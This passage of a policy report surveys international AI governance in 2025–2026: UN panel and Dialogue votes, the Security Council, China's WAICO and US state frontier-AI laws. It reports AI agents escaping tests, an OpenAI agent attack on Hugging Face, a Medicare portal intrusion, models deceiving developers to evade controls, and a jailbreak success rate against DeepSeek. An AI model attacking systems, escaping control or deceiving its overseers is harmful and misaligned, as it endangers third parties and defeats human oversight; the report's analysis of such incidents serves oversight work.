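The group should start with incident warnings. Each country could name an office that answers at any hour, and together they could agree on a one-page form and a short list of events that require a warning. This would have helped in the Medicare case, when OpenAI sent its warning to a public inbox. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it hard to refuse to use the list, since both promised early warnings in the Paris Call. Countries would still get no warning of incidents that the companies failed to notice.

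Members could also divide up the testing of models that anyone can download. Singapore, Canada and Norway might each test for one kind of danger, publish the results in the Paris Call's common format and repeat a sample of one another's tests. No developer or government could withhold access. These models are usually somewhat weaker than the best American ones, but they are worth testing because no company can withdraw them once people have copies.

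The experts following up on the September call could draft the capability thresholds, including the number of attempts, the computing budget and the state of the safeguards. They can test a draft on open models first. If they have a tested definition by the Geneva summit, governments there could debate a specific text instead of the general idea of a threshold.

The group cannot yet require testing of American models, except through EU law. Canada or Australia could pass a similar law, but a company might leave a market that small rather than comply. The group also cannot verify what a developer does with models it keeps for its own use, because it has no right to enter an American laboratory or read its records. Access requires the consent of either the company or the American government, and in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two companies to withhold new models even from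 Britain.

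## What can the United Nations do over American objection?

The leaders who signed the Norway–Finland call wanted UN members to build on existing bodies. The UN has two that deal only with AI: a scientific panel and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created both in August 2025. Six months later it appointed the panel's members over an American objection. No country has a veto in the Assembly, so a majority can set up bodies that the United States opposes, but it cannot give them power over American companies.

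### The two mandates

Both mandates come from UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals rather than government delegates. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They publish an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and can add shorter briefs on particular themes.

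The panel reviews existing research. It has no right to test models, question companies' staff or demand documents. Its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive", so it can describe how agents escaped from a test but should not tell governments which safeguards to require.

The AI panel issues its own reports, so American officials cannot soften the wording. In this respect it is more independent than the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, whose main summaries governments approve line by line. But a government can more easily ignore a finding it never approved.

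The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups discuss topics including safe AI, human rights, open models and the needs of developing countries. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, then write a non-binding summary.

Neither body is allowed to deal with military AI, which the General Assembly handles separately. In late 2025, the Assembly adopted a new text on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

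### From no vote to 117–2

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, on AI, without a vote on 26 August 2025. American diplomats let it pass, though they objected to another text that day. According to the UN's record of the meeting, they demanded a vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and were alone in opposing it.

When the Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026, the United States had changed its approach and requested a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the appointments 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

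The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's record. She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Inquirer also quotes her refusing to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complaining that the UN had chosen the panel's members in a "nontransparent way".

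The charge of overreach is hard to support because the resolution gives neither body the power to regulate. A more plausible worry is that the scientists' findings will shape rules that others write later. That worry has some basis, because UN Secretary-General António Guterres has since mentioned the panel while arguing for an international framework with independent oversight.

The fear of authoritarian influence has less support. The Republic reports that the panel's 40 members include two Americans and two Chinese. Ukraine objected more narrowly to a Russian member with close links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank. Ukraine abstained but still supported the panel.

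The complaint about selection has some merit. UN agencies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, Guterres recommended 40, and the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so no government could reject one name without rejecting them all. Britain's delegate asked the new members to publish rules for how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements. Publishing such rules would meet part of the American objection without abolishing the panel.

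### The panel's first findings

The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote. The panel found that AI was advancing rapidly, especially in reasoning, coding and science, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). It also identified risks including misinformation, discrimination, cyberattacks and superintelligence that people might struggle to control.

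Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) mentions two findings that matter for frontier safety. The panel saw no robust way to evaluate autonomous agents, and it found that AI governance was largely voluntary and concentrated inside companies. Specialists already knew both, but the point about agents was well timed because OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face ten days later.

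In September the panel published a brief on agents and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. The brief discussed the Hugging Face attack and, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, concluded that the incident gave no assurance that people can reliably keep such systems under control.

The panel did not need the American government's help to write this, but it did need help from the companies. OpenAI and the evaluators at METR had already published detailed accounts of the attack. If OpenAI had kept its records private, the panel would have had little to review beyond what Hugging Face could see as the target.

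### What governments agreed on in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, counted more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) reports more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), but it may have counted people who were in Geneva for two other UN technology conferences that week.

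These totals do not identify the delegations, so they don't show whether the United States sent one. Attending would have committed it to nothing.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs observed. Participants thought that AI could do a lot for development if people weighed the opportunities against the risks. They agreed that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit, and that AI systems must respect human rights and protect children in particular. They also agreed that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

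The list does not mention testing frontier models, reporting incidents or losing control of AI. The written submissions to the organisers help to explain why. Among the groups that sent more than 1,500 of them, only governments put capacity-building first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Most other groups put safety first. The governments' choice is understandable, since most UN members have no frontier developer to supervise and many lack the computers to run advanced AI at all. A forum open to every state will therefore tend to spend its two days on access.

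Some proposals from Geneva could still be useful for safety. Chatham House describes a plan for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would connect existing initiatives without creating a regulator. Costa Rica suggested countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House thinks this could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports in compatible formats. It accepts that none of this would bind the United States or China, but shared terms would at least help an official in Nairobi understand a warning from Canberra.

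The next Dialogue, with co-chairs from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs have a harder job than their predecessors because the resolution requires them to hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for AI governance. Governments will use these understandings when they review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both AI bodies, in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

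At that review the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue, and a majority could renew them over American opposition. But a text would not reflect much common understanding if the country with most of the leading developers rejected it.

### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council is the UN body that can impose binding obligations on member states in the name of peace and security. On 23 September 2026 France, as Council president that month, convened a meeting on AI. It was the Council's first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

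The Council had discussed AI before. In December 2024, under President Biden, the United States itself called a meeting on the subject. *Secretary-General Tells Security Council That ‘AI’ Must Never Equal ‘Advancing Inequality’* records Guterres thanking it for doing so.

France argued that frontier AI belongs before the Security Council because it makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said governments could not leave public safety to technology companies. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also called for frontier AI to be licensed, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

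Bengio was presumably speaking for himself about licensing, since the panel's reports cannot prescribe policy. But a co-chair who campaigns for licences makes it easier for Washington to claim that the panel will become a regulator.

Kratsios rejected any global regulator, and Russia, which like the United States has a veto, was also sceptical. Its deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on controls for itself and that international talks should proceed by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

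The Security Council adopts a resolution if at least nine of its fifteen members vote for it and no permanent member (the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France) votes against it. A permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution. Procedural decisions are exempt from the veto, so the United States could not have vetoed the September meeting. But if France proposed sending inspectors into American AI laboratories, the United States could veto the proposal even if the other fourteen members supported it. It could also veto any sanctions against it for refusing the inspections.

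The Council might pass a narrower measure modelled on resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in 2004. That resolution obliges every state to have laws against terrorists and other private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the September meeting that all countries could support a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The new measure would leave enforcement to national governments, as both Washington and Moscow prefer. It would cover people who misuse AI, but not an agent that escapes from a company's own test.

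### Why Europe voted with the United States

In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every member state, voted on a Russian draft resolution about AI. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Its title expressed support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and the text affirmed the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. According to the Russian news site CNews, Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft also urged wider access to AI for developing countries and warned against a monopoly by a few companies and states.

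The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Brazil, India, China and Mexico voted in favour. The United States voted against it, as did the EU countries, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Norway and Switzerland, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
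| 26 August 2025 | Create the panel and the Dialogue | No vote taken | – | – |
| 12 February 2026 | Appoint the panel's members | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2026 | Approve the Russian draft in committee | 79 | 57 | 42 or 47 |

Russian media report 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes, citing a UN press release, reports 47. EconoTimes may have mixed up two votes, because the committee also had 47 abstentions on a trade text at the same session. However, turnout on other texts that day fits 47 better than 42. The difference does not affect the result, because abstentions do not count towards the majority. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December.

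Chumakov said that Western countries objected to sharing technology and were using tricks to delay important decisions. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was meant to influence the UN's separate digital review before governments had properly discussed it. Canada said its objections, and those of Australia and New Zealand, were mainly procedural. The United States objected to the draft's content, which it thought favoured particular technologies.

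The procedural objections are credible because many of the same governments had welcomed the panel in February. Norway, Canada and Australia had also signed the September call for a new UN-linked institution. They want the UN to have a role in AI but did not want Russia to define it. They may also have disliked the language on monopolies, as Chumakov suspects, and objecting to procedure would have let them politely avoid arguing against poor countries.

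Russia was also inconsistent. Its diplomat insisted on consensus in September, but two months later Russia pressed ahead with a text that 57 countries opposed.

Many developing countries mainly want access to AI, while the signatories of the September call put more weight on controlling it. UN members would have to settle this dispute even if the United States dropped all its objections. The two aims are partly compatible, but diplomats have limited time, and the vote suggests that they will spend much of the 2027 review on who gets the technology.

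### Guterres's framework

Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December 2026, asked for more than the existing bodies can provide in his last weeks in office. On 23 November he opened an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown. He called on states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

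The UN chief suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for independent oversight, as Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* reports. He also wanted countries to share lessons from serious incidents and be able to test AI under local conditions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). A model that refuses dangerous requests in English may not refuse them in Swahili, so local testing has a safety purpose as well as a political one.

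The request was milder by the end of the summit. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes Guterres announcing a call from Bridgetown for states to "begin discussions" on a framework. Neither version specifies who would carry out the oversight or how they would get access to a model.

In a video message to the same summit, President Macron said that 18 national leaders and 11 AI company leaders had now signed his Paris Call. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. Governments could impose that condition under their own laws, without the UN.

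Guterres repeated his appeal at the Security Council a few days later, but his successor will have to decide how hard to push. The timing is at least convenient, because a year from Bridgetown is November 2027, soon after the Assembly is due to begin reviewing the Global Digital Compact.

### What a majority can create

Washington has several ways to limit what the UN does, and which of them it can use depends on the kind of decision.

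| Step | Who decides | What the United States can do |
|---|---|---|
| Commission a report or start a forum | General Assembly, normally by simple majority | Vote against it or stay away |
| Add money to the UN budget | General Assembly, by two-thirds | Pay late or not in full |
| Negotiate a treaty | The states that take part | Stay out, and not be bound |
| Impose a binding duty on all states | Security Council | Veto it |
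| Inspect an American laboratory | The United States or the company | Refuse |

Guterres does not need American consent to publish reports or hold meetings, but he needs money. The Assembly told him to support the panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources", which are shrinking. The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, about 15% less than before, and pays for nearly 19% fewer staff, according to the UN's *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026*. The American delegate welcomed the cuts and said they would save his country $570 million.

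Approving a budget does not guarantee that members will pay it either. By the end of 2025 they owed a record $1.57 billion to the regular budget, according to the UN's *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026). The United States, which is responsible for 22% of that budget, can do more damage by withholding payment than by voting no. Spending decisions also need a two-thirds majority, and the Russian draft, with only 58% of the votes for and against, would have fallen short.

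Other governments could voluntarily pay for the UN's AI work, and the sums are small by their standards. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next Dialogue. A few rich supporters of the September call could cover those countries' travel costs. The resolution also invites companies to contribute, as long as the UN makes the payments public. The panel would be wise to refuse money from frontier developers, whose products it has to assess.

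A majority could also open negotiations on a treaty, such as the convention on AI safeguards that Singapore's foreign minister has suggested. In 2017, 122 states adopted a UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the Assembly had voted to negotiate despite American opposition. It has been in force since 2021, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined, so it has given inspectors no access to warheads. An AI convention without the United States would have the same gap, although it could commit its members to report incidents and test models in the same way.

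The General Assembly cannot put inspectors in OpenAI's offices or give them access to a model that Anthropic has not released. Without that access, UN staff could not check how much computing power a company had used in training, whether it had isolated its agents or whether its test results were accurate.

A public register of AI incidents is probably the most useful thing a majority could create for safety. The panel could compare existing definitions of an incident in one of its briefs, and the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue could try to get governments to agree on a single definition. Australia could then record the Medicare intrusion in the same form that Japan or Kenya would use for the next incident. The register would still miss any incident that the victim had not noticed and the company had not disclosed.

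## Would other countries follow a Chinese lead?

China is the only country besides the United States with several companies building models near the frontier, so a promise from Beijing could change how companies build some of the world's most capable systems. China supports the UN's two AI bodies, and since 2025 it has also published a plan for global AI governance and founded an international organisation. Dozens of governments have joined the organisation, though so far it offers them far more help with using AI than with making it safe.

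### The Action Plan, WAICO and the Xiong'an Vision

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Most of its 13 points concern computing power, data, open-source software, technical standards and help for developing countries. One covers safety and calls for risk assessments, a testing system, different rules for different levels of risk, and sharing information about threats. In the plan, China also backed the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, a month before the General Assembly created them. The plan's proposals have no deadlines, and no office is assigned to carry them out.

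At the same conference, China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), as Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is based in Shanghai and is meant to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

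WAICO is not a UN agency, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) calls it a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of a governance initiative that President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

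RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet countries, gives the fullest list of WAICO's functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together, and supporting open-source software. The Russian business site Klerk adds that WAICO will help members exchange technology, coordinate national strategies and run joint research and education projects. Neither account mentions a budget or a power to inspect companies or penalise members. China will probably pay for much of the early work, since it is the host and its foreign ministry says China is getting the organisation running.

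It is unclear whether the agreement has taken effect. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, making China the first of the then 38 founding members to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The Russian broadcaster Vesti reported that the Russian government accepted it on 18 November. Klerk reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two.

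China's third proposal is the Xiong'an Vision of October 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, it calls for rules centred on the UN and more open-source cooperation, so that developing countries get fair access to frontier AI and a voice in governing it. Mills mentions no tests or reporting duties in the proposal.

### Who has joined

The only full list of the first 29 signatories is in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, from the entertainment site Supercar Blondie. The parts of the list that can be checked agree with better-placed sources. It has ten African countries, the same number as in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, and the same six RCC members that RCC itself names. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to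 Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), which brings the count to 37, one short of the official total.

| Region | First 29 signatories | Added in late July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia and the Middle East | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
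| Europe and the former Soviet Union | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Serbia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

The Business Times' *Waico* points out that no G7 or EU country was among the first 29. None was among the next eight either. India, South Korea, Australia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are also missing from the table. Of the 19 countries in the G20, the table includes only China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. India's absence is the most awkward for Beijing, which presents WAICO as its offer to the Global South (roughly, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). India is the most populous of these countries and hosted its own AI summit five months before the signing.

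A country can join WAICO without following China. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa all signed the Norway–Finland call two months later. Kazakhstan had also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, in June (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. A government that joins all three presumably wants what each offers, and because WAICO appears to require little of its members, governments have little reason to stay out.

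### Aid, sovereignty and safety

Development is the largest part of China's offer. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, China Economic Review reports. The need is much greater. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). If China shared the places equally among those countries, each would get about eight a year. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, says researchers and developers in all of Africa have fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models (Mills, 2026).

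Tanner and colleagues report that at the Shanghai conference, China's economic planning agency released a collection of AI projects in more than 20 countries and an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including security governance. The emphasis on practical projects is sensible, because a health ministry without computers has little use for a method of testing frontier models.

State sovereignty is one of the Action Plan's stated principles. In Chinese diplomacy, sovereignty covers both a government's right to make its own rules and its right not to have another country cut off its access to technology. Xi warned in his Shanghai speech against stretching the concept of national security in AI, which The Business Times interprets as a rebuke to Washington. He also attacked export restrictions on advanced chips, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza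 artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

Other members have raised the same theme. At WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing, Iranian officials asked for affordable access to computing power and models for every country and criticised "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. They also proposed a department for AI ethics and said some members liked the idea.

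Sovereignty is a popular principle, but it can make frontier AI safety harder to verify. Outsiders can't check what a laboratory is doing unless its government lets them in, and a government that puts sovereignty first has a ready excuse to refuse. Beijing and Washington are closer on sovereignty than their speeches suggest, since Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also tells other governments to make rules for their own people.

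Chinese officials treat frontier risks as serious in their policy documents. A national framework published in September 2025 covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Since 2023, China has also required companies to put many public chatbots through a security assessment, although much of the assessment checks for politically forbidden content. But very little of China's international AI work is on the tasks needed for safety coordination.

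| Task | What China has proposed | In operation by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A testing system in the Action Plan, and an initiative to pool model evaluations | Initiative launched in July; unclear whether anyone has run a joint test |
| Incident exchange | Sharing information on threats, in the Action Plan | A channel agreed with Washington, status unclear; nothing reported in WAICO |
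| Thresholds | Different rules for different levels of risk, which the Action Plan does not define | No |

The testing initiative is the closest China has come to operational work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched it at a UN technology summit in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues report that it called on organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks. Benchmarks can measure ordinary abilities, such as translation, as well as dangerous ones, such as attacking a network, so the initiative may turn out to have little to do with dangerous capabilities. The safety institutes' network, which does not include China, was already well ahead of the initiative.

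If the initiative succeeds without a link to that network, countries could end up with two sets of test results that nobody can compare. Kenya, which belongs to both the network and WAICO, could help prevent this by proposing the network's guide as a starting point in Shanghai.

### What China signs

China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration, but it was not among the first signatories of the Norway–Finland call in September 2026. The Paris statement imposed no duties on China, whereas the Norway–Finland call was for mandatory testing and independent evaluation.

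Two days after the call, China's position in the Security Council sounded much like that of the call's signatories. CNews reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged restrictions on AI and close cooperation on safety. He said the opposing view would help "some major powers" preserve their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony.

It is unclear why China had not signed. Testing alone was probably not the obstacle, since the Chinese government can already order tests at home. It would find it harder to accept independent evaluators, who might be foreign. Norway and Finland may also have drawn up their first list mainly from governments they already worked with. India, Japan and Britain were missing from the list too, so China's absence is only weak evidence that it rejects the demands.

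### The case that China can lead

China has the most AI to regulate of any government willing to discuss global rules. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If Beijing made Chinese developers report serious incidents to WAICO, the organization would receive reports on models that no agreement among middle powers could cover.

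Chinese companies also give away many of their best models. A ministry in Zambia can download one and run it on its own computers, and neither Beijing nor Washington can then switch it off. That is a real attraction after the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models. The developer can still stop publishing new versions, but this is a better guarantee than any American company can offer while its government can overrule it.

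China has also won support at the UN. In July 2024 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored, Mills notes. The Business Times argues that WAICO can shape how countries use AI without formal authority. Technical standards could plausibly be one way to do this. If dozens of governments wrote the same specifications into their purchasing rules, companies would start building products to meet them.

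Leading by giving models away has a safety drawback, because developers cannot recall an open model once people have copies. A country that does this would have to test its models especially carefully before release, and the accounts of WAICO's functions don't include such tests.

### The case that it cannot

America's allies distrust Chinese technology. In early 2025 Australia and Taiwan barred the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from government devices, and Italy's privacy regulator blocked its chatbot. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI belongs to the government of China's main rival, and newer models may do better, but DeepSeek had published the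 model, so anyone could check the result.

Doubts about openness are harder to settle with a test. An incident system depends on people reporting things that embarrass their employer or their government. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about a new illness. Foreign officials could reasonably wonder whether an engineer at a Chinese laboratory would feel free to report an escaped agent. Companies elsewhere also keep quiet, as OpenAI did at first about the Medicare intrusion. But Australian journalists and a parliamentary inquiry could investigate that delay in public, which would be much harder in China.

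The third problem is that China has no authority over American laboratories and almost no commercial influence on them. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so a ban on sales there would cost them no revenue. Brazil and Indonesia offer them more customers, but none of WAICO's published functions would help members set joint conditions of sale.

China has a strong position in critical minerals. In October 2025 it announced wider export controls on rare earths, which are metals used in electronics and chip-making equipment, then suspended them after Xi met Trump in South Korea. China was using the controls to bargain over trade and chips. Using the same threat to make OpenAI accept inspectors would risk its truce with Washington for a benefit that every other country would share.

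Other governments are likely to follow China on access and perhaps on technical standards. They have much less reason to follow it on frontier safety, where it has offered few practical arrangements to join.

### A deal with Washington, or a following without it?

Some evidence suggests that Beijing would rather deal with Washington directly. Its most specific safety measure is the incident channel it agreed to with the United States in September, and in November Xi asked Trump for closer coordination. The Center on International Cooperation calls the agreement narrow, but it goes further than anything WAICO's members have announced on incidents.

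A direct arrangement with the United States also makes sense for China. Both countries have AI laboratories to supervise and agents that could escape, and a US warning is more useful to China than one from a country with no frontier developer. China also gains prestige from talking with the United States as an equal.

But China has kept building its own organisation, WAICO. It ratified the WAICO agreement six weeks after the deal with Washington, and that month it voted at the UN for the Russian draft on AI, which the United States and its allies opposed. A government that saw WAICO only as a bargaining chip could have neglected it once the dialogue began. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents the organisation as a response to the Global South. Its training places and standards work would also be useful to China whatever happens with Trump.

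Shortly before Trump arrived in Shenzhen in November, China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, wrote in the People's Daily that China hoped the United States would join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The invitation carried little risk because the Trump administration had already dismissed the idea that global governance was developing there, so Xie could expect a refusal that made China look like the more cooperative power.

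Beijing seems to be reserving frontier dangers for its talks with Washington and discussing access to technology with everyone else. This could leave WAICO's other members poorly informed about those dangers. If a Chinese AI agent broke into systems in several countries, American officials might hear about it in those talks while Kenya and Brazil learned of it from the news. Those members could ask China to send them the same warnings it sends to Washington, at least when an incident involves a Chinese model that they use. Beijing could agree to this without American consent.

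## Can American states and companies stand in for the federal government?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, which has had a law on frontier AI in force since 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. A foreign government that cannot reach an agreement with the White House could therefore approach the states or the companies instead. States can make binding rules for developers but have little freedom to negotiate with foreign governments. Companies can do so until Washington objects, but their promises are hard to enforce.

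### What the state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as South Korea's law. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for measuring and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law protects safety staff who report serious dangers.

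A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

California goes further than the EU on models that companies keep for their own use, which the EU's AI Act mostly exempts. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

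The weak part of SB 53 is its definition of the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report within 15 days. Most kinds of incident count only if they result in death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Medicare intrusion hurt nobody, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report it. The Hugging Face attack might have qualified, depending on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI.

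New York's RAISE Act copies much of SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein. A new office in the state's financial regulator will receive the reports and can add reporting requirements.

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits. From 2028, large developers must pay an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety plans. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and that payment cannot depend on the result. But the developer may black out sensitive passages before sending the report to officials, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right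 to see the full version.

California took a softer approach to outside checks in September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. These laws should make competent auditors easier to find, but SB 813 does not require developers to hire one.

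| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the code |
| Internal models | Regular risk summaries | Regular risk summaries | Regular risk summaries | Mostly exempt |
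| Outside checks | Voluntary | Not required | Annual audit | Commission can test the model |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The duties in these state laws to assess severe risks, protect models from theft and report incidents broadly match European ones, so a developer can reuse much of the work, but the penalties differ. A $1 million fine equals about 18 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion a year. The laws also don't let states withdraw a model from sale, as the European Commission can.

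Legislators estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) in Capitol News Illinois. Anyone abroad can read the safety plans that developers publish under these states' laws. But California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. It lets officials share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. If a Californian company reported an attack on an Australian portal, the Australian government might see only an anonymised annual summary.

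### California's case against OpenAI

California can also use older laws. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called one of 80 known incidents. The suit relies on consumer protection law and on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that endangers the public. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

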